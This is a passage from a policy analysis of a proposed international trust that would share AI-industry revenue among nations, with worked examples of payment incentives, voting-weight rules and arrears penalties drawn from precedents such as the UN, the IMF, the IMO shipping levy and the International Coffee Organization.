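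Banque Nationale de Paris, which held the account, had a conflict of interest. It worked for the UN, but its contract also let it issue letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay) for the oil buyers, and it or its affiliates issued about three-quarters of them. Some of those clients wanted to hide who was really buying the oil, which the UN needed to know. Volcker and colleagues found no evidence that the bank knew of or approved the use of its accounts for surcharges, but they concluded that it was uniquely placed to investigate and failed to do so. A trust's bank should therefore have no business with the companies that pay the levy.

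Even an honestly run account would have missed most of the illicit money. Iraq earned $10.9bn by smuggling oil outside the programme, according to a 2004 CIA investigation cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. That is about six times the $1.8bn in surcharges and kickbacks. An AI company could similarly bypass the account by billing only $90 of a $100 sale through it and having the customer pay the other $10 to an affiliate for "consulting".

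A government thinking of joining a windfall trust is in a different position from Iraq in 1991. Iraq had lost a war, had accepted that it was liable for the damage, and could legally sell oil only on the UN's terms. The Security Council had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures to restore peace, as several members recalled in the meeting that ended the Commission's mandate (UN Security Council's *The situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (2022)). A government considering a trust has no such liability, and its companies can go on selling whether it joins or not. The Council could hardly force an account on the United States or China, where nearly all the leading AI companies are based, because each can veto its resolutions.

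Iraq kept paying after 2003, under several governments and with the sanctions gone. But the UN Security Council had made the obligation binding on any later Iraqi government, so this is weak evidence about whether voluntary payers would keep paying.

### What full payment costs A

Suppose the trust deducts 12% for running costs and its reserve and divides the rest by population. For each dollar that A pays, 88 cents reach the payout. A has 30% of the people, so it gets back 26.4 cents and loses 73.6. Paying its full $12bn instead of nothing therefore costs A $8.83bn a year.

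The obvious penalty is to withhold the national allocation from members that don't pay. A would also lose its share of what B and C contribute, which is $2.11bn (30% of 88% of $8bn). That reduces the net cost of paying in full to $6.72bn. The penalty is weak because most of A's allocation comes from A's own money. A might lose its votes as well, but few governments would pay $6.72bn a year to keep votes in a fund that gives most of its money to others.

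| State | Pays | Receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12bn | $5.28bn | –$6.72bn |
| B | $6bn | $1.76bn | –$4.24bn |
| C | $2bn | $3.52bn | +$1.52bn |
| D | $0 | $7.04bn | +$7.04bn |

C has good reason to stay as long as A pays, but A's departure could lead to the trust losing all its income. If A left and gave up its allocation, the other three would share $7.04bn. B's net cost would rise to $4.99bn, and C's net gain would be only about $11m. If B then left, C would pay $2bn and get back $0.59bn, so C would probably leave too.

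No payout formula can leave every member financially better off if the fund only moves money around. Whatever some members gain, the others must lose, and they must also cover the running costs. Giving member A a larger share would make staying cheaper for A, but the money would come from member D.

The cost to A is about $22 per person, or 0.04% of national income, which is modest for such a rich country. Governments spend more than that on many things their voters barely notice. But an annual payment to foreigners is easy to attack in an election campaign, and A's AI companies would have good reason to lobby against it.

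A might have viewed membership differently before it knew that it would host most of the covered companies, because the trust would have insured it against ending up in D's position. This is a good reason to negotiate the treaty early. Once the windfall arrives, A knows it won't need the insurance, much as the winning firm in a race has no further use for a Windfall Clause. Membership would then have to bring A something else worth at least $6.72bn a year.

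### Markets, borders and technology

Access to their markets is the most valuable thing the other members could offer a large payer to stay. Rich countries such as Germany pay more into the EU budget than they receive from it, and free trade with the other members is a large part of what they get in return.

In the four-state example, suppose again that all covered revenue comes from AI and that people spend on it in proportion to national income. Customers in B, C and D then spend about $308bn. If A's companies have 60% of that market, the same share they have of the whole market, they sell about $185bn there. If those countries shut them out, they would lose $46bn a year in profit, assuming a 25% profit margin.

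That is nearly seven times what membership costs A, so a ban would be a powerful threat if A believed it. But A could retaliate, and B, C and D would have to give up products that their hospitals, banks and schools may depend on. B's and C's companies could replace some of these products, but probably not all at once.

A border charge would do less damage. The remaining members could tax sales by companies from countries outside the trust, and drop the tax when those countries joined. At 2%, the tax would take $3.7bn a year from A's companies, so joining would cost A only about $3bn more than staying out. At about 3.6%, A would have nothing to gain by staying out.

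These figures assume that A's companies bear the whole charge. If they passed half of it on to customers, the rate would have to be about 7.3%, and people in D would be paying part of a penalty meant for A. The trust would also need most of A's foreign customers to live in member countries. *For an international Sustainable Union* includes a similar tariff for carbon, charged on imports from outside the union so that they have no advantage over goods made inside it. A carbon tariff has a separate justification because the imported goods caused emissions. A tariff on AI from countries that haven't joined a revenue-sharing fund would look more like plain coercion, and A's lawyers might well argue that it broke trade rules.

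C and D might join in return for chips, computing time or advanced models. A already has these, so offering them would do little to persuade it to join. B could use technology as leverage over A only if B made something that A's companies needed and could not buy elsewhere. Otherwise A has the leverage, and it could threaten to withhold technology to persuade other countries to accept a lower levy.

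### Contributions that depend on who else joins

Another approach is to make each member's payments depend on the others'. Edenhofer, Kalkuhl and Stern (2025), in *How to scale up effective international climate finance by the EU*, a report from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, work this out for countries that import fossil fuels. Their oil scheme has four parts:

1. Each member charges the same percentage levy on the oil it imports.
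2. The money goes into a fund that pays the governments of poorer countries to burn less oil.
3. Lower demand reduces the world oil price and slows climate change, so the countries that pay also benefit.
4. When a country joins or leaves, a formula resets the levy to whatever rate is best for the remaining members as a group.

Payers benefit substantially. Edenhofer and colleagues estimate that for each tonne of CO2 avoided through lower oil demand, the EU gains about $37 from cheaper oil and $7 from reduced climate damage. The table gives their results for three possible groups. The last three columns show how much a country gains for each dollar that taking part costs it.

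| Members | Levy | Raised per year | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.9% | $3.0bn | $1.50 | | |
| EU and China | 3.1% | $19.9bn | $1.20 | $1.11 | |
| EU, China and India | 9.6% | $32.7bn | $1.09 | $0.996 | $0.49 |

If China left the group of two, the EU would cut its levy from 3.1% to 0.9% and the fund would shrink by almost $17bn. China would save its own contribution, but it would lose more from higher oil prices and a warmer climate. The EU's threat to cut its levy is credible because 0.9% is the rate that suits it when it acts alone, so carrying out the threat would not hurt it.

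India would stay out because it imports less than half as much oil as China and so gains much less when the fund grows. If India joined, China would also fall just short of breaking even. The EU and China are therefore the largest group whose members would all stay, and China's margin in that group is only 11 cents on the dollar.

Edenhofer and colleagues estimate the total at $66bn a year, including similar schemes for coal and gas. That figure depends heavily on how much governments care about the climate. It values the worldwide damage from a tonne of CO2 at $200, and at $50 the total drops to $19bn.

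The same rule would not keep A in the windfall trust. If B and C promised to stop paying if A left, A would lose its $2.11bn share of their contributions by leaving, the same amount it would lose if the trust withheld its allocation. Staying would still cost A $6.72bn. The Potsdam scheme works because the other members' money buys something that each payer wants, whereas A gets nothing from a cash payment to D except, perhaps, goodwill.

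It would be different if the trust spent its $17.6bn on something A valued, such as protection against AI-aided cyberattacks. If B and C would carry on alone, A could get $7.04bn of protection without paying, so it would pay only if each dollar the trust spent was worth at least $1.14 to it. If B and C would stop, A would pay if each dollar was worth at least 68 cents to it. An adjustable levy could therefore make a real difference to a fund for shared safety. But D's people would then get protection instead of cash, and they may need clinics more.

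Edenhofer and colleagues face the same conflict. A fund that aims only to cut emissions sends very little to low-income countries, because they produce less than 1% of emissions from fossil fuels. The researchers also designed a version that would give those countries 17 times as large a share of the oil fund. This version would increase overall welfare by the researchers' measure, but the EU and China would contribute 30% less.

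The Sustainable Union proposal uses conditions more to protect paying countries than to keep them from leaving. If European countries joined but the United States and Japan did not, Europe's contribution could fall by half. Countries could also make their membership conditional on others joining. The EU, for example, might join only if members accounted for 60% of world emissions, which in practice would mean waiting for China, which produces about 30%. The proposal acknowledges that the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia are unlikely to join soon.

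B would probably want a condition like this, since A's absence would raise B's costs. But if B joined only on condition that members had more than 40% of covered revenue, A could prevent the trust from starting by staying out, because B and C together have exactly 40%.

### The charge on shipping

The IMO negotiations are the best recent test of whether governments will create a compulsory international charge. In 2023, IMO members agreed that shipping, which produces about 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, should reach net zero by or around 2050. They then had to decide how to make shipowners pay.

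Pacific island states wanted a flat levy of at least $150 per tonne of shipping emissions. More than 60 countries supported some form of levy. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents over 80% of commercial ships, also supported one but suggested starting at $20. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and other large developing countries preferred a system in which ships that missed a fuel standard would buy credits. On 11 April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved a compromise by 63 votes to 16 (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*).

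The IMO's Net-Zero Framework set two targets for emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel. In 2028 the easier one would require a 4% cut and the stricter one 17%. A ship would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the easier target and $100 a tonne for those between the two. A ship that burns ordinary fuel and emits 10,000 tonnes a year would pay for 400 tonnes at $380 and 1,300 tonnes at $100, a total of $282,000. Under the flat $100 levy that the EU had proposed, it would have paid $1m.

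Researchers at University College London expected the framework to raise $11bn to $12bn a year at first. The fund would have rewarded ships for using clean fuels and helped poorer countries with the transition, rather than making general payouts. In other ways the framework closely resembled a treaty levy, and the IMO's procedures made it easier to adopt than a new treaty. It was an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships. Two-thirds of the Annex's parties present and voting had to approve it. The amendment would then bind every party that did not formally object, unless a third of them, or those with half the world's shipping tonnage, objected within a set period.

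Members were due to vote on adopting the IMO Net-Zero Framework in October 2025. The Trump administration threatened countries that supported it with tariffs and sanctions, and members agreed to postpone the decision for a year (IMO, 2025). The delay seemed harmless at first. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the framework had come through further negotiations largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and oil producers to weaken it.

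The committee next met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and closed without adopting the framework or holding the vote. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended this by saying that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out later. Members agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to start complying in 2030.

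Part of the dispute is whether the IMO may demand money at all. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations considered any mechanism with mandatory contributions outside the scope of Annex VI. The Annex deals with air pollution and energy efficiency, so on this view countries that accepted it agreed to limits on pollution but not to payments into a fund. A related objection is that the framework is a global carbon tax. The IMO replies in its guide that ships pay only if they miss a target, and that those doing better can earn credits.

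That answer is partly convincing, since a shipowner could avoid paying by switching fuel. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because few ships could have met the stricter target at first and the fund was a central part of the plan. If the critics are right, a compulsory charge would need a new treaty, which would bind only the countries that ratified it. A windfall trust would need a new treaty anyway, so it would avoid the argument over scope but lose the advantage of a procedure in which silence counts as consent.

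The United States has proposed voluntary rewards instead of a compulsory price. The new outline also contains an "invest compliance option", based on a proposal by a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that a company that missed its target could invest in projects to clean up shipping, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would then go to profitable projects, and that small island states would be the last to benefit. The equivalent for the windfall trust would be to let A's companies meet the levy by building data centres in D that they owned themselves. D might get some useful investment, but it would receive no money to spend as it chose.

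Most governments still seem to want the charge. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries backed the framework's core design, including the fund, but a handful blocked progress. The supporters might have won a vote, and the 2027 talks could still produce a compulsory charge.

Even so, the delay is discouraging for a windfall trust. The shipping charge had an existing treaty behind it, ports that could enforce it and an industry association that wanted one set of global rules. The United States is not one of the largest countries in shipping, and it opposed the charge mainly by threatening tariffs on unrelated trade. A has more at stake in the windfall trust than the United States had in the shipping charge, because A would supply 60% of the money.

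### A tax treaty that needed the United States

Pillar One, the OECD's plan to share out taxing rights, ran into trouble for a similar reason. It would cover multinationals with revenue above €20bn and profits above 10% of revenue. Countries where their customers live could tax a quarter of the profit above that 10%, wherever the companies had their offices. In return, governments would give up their own taxes on digital services, which mostly fall on American companies.

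This was a sensible bargain to offer a large payer. The United States would lose some tax revenue, but its companies would face one set of rules instead of a growing number of national taxes. The windfall trust could offer A the same benefit by requiring members to drop their own AI levies. However, the value of this offer depends on how likely other countries are to impose those levies without it. If A can use tariff threats to stop them, it does not need to pay into the trust to avoid the levies.

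The OECD's Pillar One plan has stalled. The OECD published the treaty text in October 2023, but governments missed their target of signing it by mid-2024. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress approved it.

The treaty cannot take effect without the United States. It must be ratified by at least 30 countries that together hold at least 600 of 999 points, which the text assigns mainly according to where the affected companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points, so all the others together have 513. The founders of a windfall trust could set a lower threshold and start without A, but B would then pay $6bn a year and get back about $1bn.

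## Who votes, and with what weight

State A would supply 60% of the trust's money if it paid in full, so its government would want a large say in how the trust is run. D would supply nothing but would depend on the payout more than anyone else. Members have to approve a budget, choose auditors, decide how much to hold in reserve and rule on requests for more time to pay, so they need a voting rule for when they disagree. Researchers have not settled on such a rule for AI bodies in general. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals, lists the choice between consensus and a simple majority as an open question.

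### Volume, payment and compliance

A treaty could hand out votes in proportion to any of these quantities:

- Volume: a state's covered revenue divided by everyone's. A has $600bn of $1,000bn, or 60%.
- Payment: the money a state has paid divided by all the money paid. A has paid $6bn of $14bn, or 42.9%.
- Compliance: a state's compliance ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. A's ratio is 0.5 and the other three have 1 each, so A has 0.5 out of 3.5, or 14.3%.

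| State | By volume | By payment | By compliance | Average of payment and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| B | 30% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| C | 10% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

Payment-weighted votes depend mostly on size, rather than on whether members pay what they owe. C has paid everything it owes but gets a third as many votes as A, which has paid half. If all four paid in full, their payment-weighted votes would be 60, 30, 10 and 0%, the same as their votes by volume. With a single levy rate, the two rules differ only when a member is in arrears.

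A compliance-weighted vote does not depend on a state's size. If every state paid, each would have 25% of the votes, so the rule amounts to one state, one vote, with fewer votes for states that owe money. D would like this, but A would be paying 60% of the money for a quarter of the votes and might well refuse to sign.

One compromise is to average the payment and compliance shares. If A paid its missing $6bn under this rule, its payment share would rise to 60% and its compliance share to 25%, for an average of 42.5%. A would gain 13.9 percentage points of voting weight, at roughly $430m a point.

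A gains more power than the percentages alone show. With 28.6% of the votes, A needs the support of either B or both C and D to win a simple majority. With 42.5%, it needs only one of the three, and they can defeat it only by voting together.

A's gain in voting share comes from the others. B's vote would fall from 35.7% to 27.5%, although B would also receive about $0.5bn more from the payout, based on its 10% share of the population and after the 12% deduction for costs and reserves. If B cares more about control than money, it has a reason to be lenient about A's debt.

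The two shares need not count equally. But if the payment share counted for more than about 71% of the total, A could outvote everyone else combined by paying in full.

### Coffee votes

The International Coffee Organization (ICO) has long weighted votes by the volume of coffee traded. Its members are governments of countries that export or import coffee, and its 2007 agreement is still in force. Article 12 of that agreement, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 June 2008* (2008), gives exporting members 1,000 votes to share and importing members another 1,000. Each member gets five basic votes. The rest depend on how much coffee it traded over the previous four calendar years, and no member may hold two-thirds or more of its group's votes.

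Members try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs 70% of the exporters' votes and 70% of the importers' votes, counted separately among those present and voting.

ICO members pay dues in proportion to their votes. In the ICO's figures for unpaid bills for the coffee year 2025/26, India, with 60 votes, owed £72,960 and Gabon, with five, owed £6,080, which implies a rate of £1,216 a vote. Because trade volume determines votes, a member can gain more say by trading more coffee but not by paying more.

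A member of the International Coffee Organization (ICO) that hasn't paid in full within six months of the due date loses its votes until it does, and still owes the money. The ICO then shares out the lost votes among the other members of the group. The table compares the ICO's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025), which shows votes before any suspensions, with its *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026).

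| Member | Votes before suspensions | Votes in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 325 | 358 |
| Vietnam | 89 | 97 |
| 14 exporters in long-standing arrears | 79 | 0 |
| European Union | 666 | 666 |
| Japan | 99 | 139 |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 100 |
| Russia | 83 | 0 |
| Tunisia | 12 | 0 |

Most of the 14 suspended exporters are poor countries, among them Malawi, Sierra Leone and Yemen. The 14 together supplied 1.3% of members' exports and owed about £423,000. Liberia exported an average of only 163 bags a year but owed £78,840, nearly 13 times the current minimum annual bill. The suspension rule is meant to discipline debtors, but in practice it has moved 33 of the 79 votes these countries lost to Brazil, which already had by far the most votes of any exporter.

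The rule can also take away all of a member's votes over a small debt. The ICO may overlook a shortfall of up to £1,000 or 5% of a member's dues, whichever is greater, if the member pays it the following year. Burundi owed £992 from earlier years and kept its votes, but Tunisia owed £1,175 and lost all 12 of its votes, apparently because it was £175 over the limit. A compliance ratio would avoid this, because a member with a small debt would lose only a small part of its vote.

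There is little sign that losing their votes persuades the poorest debtors to pay. The same 14 exporters had no votes in October 2025 and in March 2026. In the International Coffee Organization's *Temporary Suspension of Members in Persistent Arrears* (2020), the council went further and suspended the membership of countries more than 21 months behind on their dues. These countries can return by paying in full or agreeing a repayment plan, and they owe no new dues while suspended.

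That last provision is humane for Malawi, but it would be a mistake in a windfall trust, because A would save $12bn a year if the trust suspended it and stopped charging it.

The coffee members have agreed to change the formula. The International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022) would base half of the votes above the basic five on the volume of trade and half on its value. Dues would be calculated directly from the trade figures, with every member paying at least 0.25% of the budget. The new agreement needs the support of two-thirds of the exporters' votes and two-thirds of the importers'. By March 2026 it had 28.3% and 15.2% respectively, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Decisions and Resolutions adopted at the 141st Session* (2026). The EU, which holds two-thirds of the importers' votes, had still not ratified it. The founders of a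 trust should expect their first voting formula to stay in force for a long time.

### Quotas at the IMF

A member's votes in the IMF depend mostly on its quota, which determines how much it pays in and affects how much it can borrow. Under Article XII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement, each member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) of quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up 5.502% of the total.

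If the trust used this rule with annual payments in place of quotas, D would have 1.4% of the votes and A would have 41.9%. Basic votes on this scale let a poor state take part in decisions but give it almost no influence over them.

The IMF formula that guides quotas gives half its weight to the size of a country's economy. The rest depends on the country's openness to trade and finance, the variability of its income from abroad, and its reserves. Countries negotiate the actual quotas, and changing them requires 85% of the total vote. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change.

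In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved votes towards emerging economies, but it took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress did not agree until the end of 2015. Letting the largest payer block changes can keep that country in the institution, but it also lets its legislature delay a reform for every other member, in this case by five years.

The IMF can suspend a member's voting rights for failing to meet its obligations, with the approval of 70% of the total vote. It did so with Sudan in 1993 and Zaire in 1994, both poor countries that had fallen behind on their debts to the Fund. A large contributor would be much harder to punish. Under a payment-weighted rule, A would hold 42.9% of the trust's votes even after paying only half its bill, so it could block its own suspension unless the treaty barred it from voting on its own case.

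### Two majorities at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, mostly with money from richer ones. Its council has 32 members, most of whom represent groups of countries. The council normally decides by consensus. If it can't, its governing instrument requires a double majority, which means support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have made 60% of total contributions.

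Requiring support from both donors and recipients prevents donors from imposing decisions on recipients and recipients from spending donors' money without their agreement. This is probably the fairest voting rule for a fund whose payers and beneficiaries are different countries. The council of the International Seabed Authority has a related system, with separate chambers for different interests.

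But the rule would be too generous to A. A proposal in the four-state trust would need support from at least three states that have together paid 60% of the money. B, C and D have together paid only 57.1%, so A could block any proposal while owing $6bn.

The GEF also counts contributions cumulatively, so a donor keeps the votes from its past payments. Suppose A paid in full for ten years and then stopped, while B and C went on paying. When it stopped, A would have contributed $120bn, and B and C $80bn between them. B and C would need almost 13 more years of payments to reach 60% of the total, and until then A would keep its veto without paying any more.

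The double majority would work better for the trust if it counted only the latest year's payments and required more than half of the money instead of 60%. To block a proposal, A would then have to pay at least $8bn, as much as B and C pay together. This would give A a strong reason to raise its payment from $6bn to $8bn, but no further reason to pay the last $4bn, so the trust would still need the compliance ratio for the other majority.

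### Article 19

The best-known penalty for unpaid dues is in Article 19 of the UN Charter. A member has no vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly can let the member vote anyway if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. The penalty doesn't apply in the Security Council, so any of the five permanent members would keep its vote and its veto even if it were in arrears.

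Like the compliance ratio, this test measures a country's debt against its own bill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in January 2026 the United States owed the regular budget nearly $2.2bn and still had its vote, while Venezuela had lost its vote with arrears of $38m. The United States owed nearly 60 times as much, but its annual bill is 22% of a $3.45bn budget, or about $760m.

The two-year limit would take effect slowly. If A kept paying half of its $12bn a year, its arrears would reach the $24bn limit only after four years. It could then withhold nearly $24bn indefinitely by paying each new bill in full and just enough of the old debt to stay below the limit. The compliance ratio would cut A's vote in the first year. The treaty should also credit payments to the oldest debt first, as the coffee organisation does for members in long-standing arrears. Otherwise A could pay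 in full in a year with important votes and leave its earlier debts unpaid.

The UN applies Article 19 in most years, usually to a handful of members. Eight lost their votes in January 2022, including Iran, Sudan and Vanuatu. Most were small or poor, and some soon paid enough to get their votes back. Iran had the money but could not easily transfer it because of American sanctions. South Korea paid about $18m to the UN from Iranian funds frozen in its banks, and Iran regained its vote.

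The UN has been much more cautious with powerful states. By 1964 the Soviet Union had refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, and it owed enough to lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding almost no formal votes that session. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty, and the Soviet Union kept its vote without having paid.

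The UN now describes the penalty as automatic. In January 2026, China Daily quoted UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric as saying that losing a vote is "not a decision of the Secretary-General" but follows from the Charter. A penalty that nobody has to vote for is easier to apply to a powerful country, though members can still find a way around it, as they did in 1964.

### Does losing a vote make governments pay?

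UN members are supposed to pay within 30 days of receiving their bills, but the only penalty for lateness is the possible loss of their vote. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations* (2024) calls this threat the primary incentive to pay. If so, the main incentive isn't very strong. Dozens of countries pay late or not at all, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.568bn in unpaid dues, more than twice as much as a year earlier (Associated Press, 2026). The United States probably owed about nine-tenths of that, judging by its debt a month later.

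The most useful test since then has been the United States, which paid nothing in 2025. The newsletter writer casquebleu, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, expected it to lose its UN vote in 2027 or 2028, because keeping the vote would require paying about a full year's dues every year, which Washington was unlikely to do. In August 2026 the Trump administration began a transfer of $725m, close to a full year's bill for the regular budget.

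The United States planned to pay $725 million towards its UN debt, less than 20% of the more than $4bn it owed, according to KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters story. The money arrived in September. The UN's deputy spokesman said the United States still owed $1.312bn to the regular budget but was no longer at risk of losing its General Assembly vote in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

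The government appears to have paid little more than it needed to keep its vote. It may have had other motives, and a single payment is limited evidence. But the episode suggests that even a very powerful country values its vote to some extent, and that a two-year limit mostly leads debtors to keep their arrears just below it.

The willingness to pay may not last. *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, argued that Washington should not spend billions to preserve one vote out of 193. A trust could offer A much more than one vote in 193, but A's bill of $12bn would be almost 16 times the American share of the UN's regular budget.

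Non-payment can do a different kind of damage if a fund hands out money it never received. The UN had been returning unspent budget money to members even when some of that money had never come in. In mid-2026 the General Assembly began a four-year trial that limits the refunds to money the UN has. The trust should base national allocations on the $14bn it has received, not the $20bn it is owed.

### Members that can't pay

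Compliance weighting penalises a state that can't pay as heavily as one that refuses to. The levy offers some protection, since D owes nothing and C's bill falls when its companies' sales fall. But C's government might collect the $2bn and then need it for a flood or a war. Sanctions can also stop a willing state from paying. Part of Russia's debt to the coffee organisation built up while officials worked out whether they needed a British licence to accept the money. They learned in February 2026 that they didn't, but in March the payment was still with the Russian treasury and a bank.

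The usual remedy is a waiver. In 2022 the General Assembly let Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia keep their votes despite their arrears. Curl describes how CERN, the European physics laboratory, temporarily suspended Greece's fees and let it remain a member during its debt crisis in 2011, when Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying CERN. The trust could likewise postpone a member's bill and leave the postponed amount out of the compliance ratio.

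Waivers reduce the money available for payouts, and the members who grant them have a conflict of interest. Suppose votes depended only on compliance and C could pay nothing. B and D would each have 40% of the vote without a waiver, but 28.6% with one. They might turn down a deserving request to protect their own votes, or approve an undeserving one to win C's support. A small independent panel would be a better judge. The treaty should also limit waivers to members below a certain income, because otherwise A would look for grounds to request one.

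### Members that get their bills cut

A state can raise its compliance ratio by paying more or by owing less. If A persuaded the trust to assess it at $6bn instead of $12bn, its ratio would rise from 0.5 to 1 without A paying any more. Its share of the vote, if weighted by compliance alone, would rise from 14.3% to 25%.

Large payers bargain over their bills. After the United States ran up large arrears in the 1990s, Congress made a lower assessment one of its conditions for clearing them. In December 2000 the General Assembly lowered the cap on any member's share of the UN's regular budget from 25% to 22%. At the size of the 2026 budget, that cut saves the United States about $104m a year.

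A's government could also quietly lower its bill by making little effort to track its companies' sales. The remedy is an independent audit of the figures behind each assessment. Coffee exports are easier to check than AI sales because each shipment needs a certificate of origin and the importing country records it too. The trust could run a similar check by comparing the sales A reports with the purchases that customers in B, C and D report.

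An audit would cost money and need A's consent, and it can't stop A from openly negotiating a discount. The averaged rule discourages this a little, because a smaller bill reduces A's payment share and therefore its vote. With its bill cut to $6bn, A would have 33.9% of the averaged vote, compared with 42.5% if it paid the full $12bn. But many finance ministers would accept a smaller vote to save $6bn a year.

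### Who decides that a member has paid

When payment determines votes, the official who certifies payments can change the outcome of a vote. Under the averaged rule, 13.9 percentage points of voting weight depend on whether A's missing $6bn counts as paid.

A might say that it had sent the money but a bank had held it up, or that it didn't owe the full amount. According to casquebleu, the United States has withheld parts of its UN dues since 1980, sometimes until the UN met certain conditions and sometimes without setting any conditions. A could similarly refuse to pay for a programme it disliked and insist that its compliance ratio was still 1.

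The simplest safeguard is for the trust's bank to report what it has received on a fixed date, and for an outside auditor to confirm it. Neither should answer to the members. In a real dispute, a member could pay the contested sum into an escrow account, where it would count towards that member's vote until arbitrators decided.

With escrow, D can't spend the money until the dispute is settled. A could dispute half its bill every year and keep its full vote, although it would still have to pay the disputed amount into escrow. A six-month deadline for the arbitrators would limit the delay but give them less time to examine a complicated bill.

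### Members with little at stake

Under compliance weighting alone, C and D would have 57.1% of the votes after paying $2bn of the trust's $14bn. They could vote to double the levy to 4%. If A kept paying half its bill, D's payout would rise from $4.9bn to $9.9bn, and C's net gain would double to about $0.9bn. B, which has always paid on time, would see its net cost rise from $4.8bn to $9.5bn.

The problem gets worse as membership grows. If ten more states like D joined, A would have 3.7% of the votes, or 7.1% if it paid in full. Most countries have little or no revenue from advanced AI, so a trust open to all of them would resemble this larger group much more than the four-state version.

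Accepting some of this is defensible. Curl suggests that an AI organisation might separate votes from funding to give developing countries a stronger voice, and notes that each CERN member has one vote whatever it contributes. But CERN's members get a laboratory in return for their money, while a country like A would be voting on how much of its own money to send abroad.

One remedy is to let a minority block a change in the levy, by also requiring the support of members that have paid more than half of the money. C and D would then fail, because they have paid only 14.3%. They could still win if B joined them, because the three have paid 57.1%. Once A had paid in full, it could block the change by itself. The drawback is deadlock, which would usually favour members that prefer the existing rate.

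Another remedy is to fix the levy rate, the payout formula and the permitted uses of the money in the treaty, and require every member to ratify any change. This would protect A and B from a higher levy, and D from an alliance of rich states that wanted to cut its share. But such changes can be slow, as the coffee agreement shows, so a rate that turned out to be too low might stay in place for a decade.

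Protected matters also make the vote less valuable. If the treaty fixes how much A pays and who gets the money, A votes only on the budget, the reserve and a few appointments, so losing its vote would be a mild punishment. The drafters will therefore struggle to reassure members by leaving little to vote on while also making the loss of a vote a serious penalty.

### A large payer that leaves

A large payer that keeps losing votes can stop paying or leave. In October 2011, the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with the United States voting against. American law barred funding for any UN agency that did this, so the United States stopped paying its 22% of the budget.

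The United States had already stopped paying UNESCO when it lost its vote there in 2013, and the loss made no visible difference to its payments for nearly a decade. The country left at the end of 2018 and came back in 2023, partly because American officials wanted influence over the agency's work on AI, which they worried China was shaping in their absence. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again.

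The United States left the International Coffee Agreement even though members' votes were in proportion to their trade. It is the world's largest coffee consumer and had been a driving force in founding the organisation that runs the agreement. It gave notice on 29 March 2018 and was out by 27 June, as BeanScene's *International Coffee Council asks US to reconsider planned withdrawal* reported. Importing members always share 1,000 votes and pay according to their votes, so those that stayed had to cover the American share of the budget or agree to spend less.

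The founders would probably have to offer A a veto over major decisions, because it would remove one of A's reasons for leaving the trust. But if A's voters object to the payments themselves, no voting arrangement is likely to make up for a net cost of $6.72bn a year. The treaty could require two or three years' notice and payment of all arrears before a member left, which would give D time to find other money for its clinics. Those terms would make A more reluctant to join, and the other members would still need a way to collect from a country that was leaving.

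## From receipts to national allocations

The four-state trust must divide the $14bn it has received. The treaty would set out what to deduct first, what formula to use for the rest and who in each country receives the money.

### The order of deductions

1. Running costs. The trust spends 2% of receipts, or $0.28bn, on staff, auditors and bank charges.
2. Reserve. It puts 10% of receipts, or $1.4bn, aside for bad years.
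3. Net proceeds. The remaining $12.32bn goes to the national allocations.

If the trust took the 10% after paying its costs, instead of from total receipts, the reserve would get $28m less each year.

The 2% should be a ceiling, and it is probably generous, since the commission that handled the Kuwait claims spent less than half that share. A ceiling in dollars would be safer than a percentage, because if A stopped paying, receipts would fall to $8bn and a 2% ceiling would force the trust to cut its auditors just when it needed them.

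The reserve is small at first, with one year's deposit covering about six weeks of payouts. Losing A's $6bn would cut net proceeds by $5.28bn, and the trust would need almost four years of deposits to cover that loss for one year.

### Formulas for dividing the money

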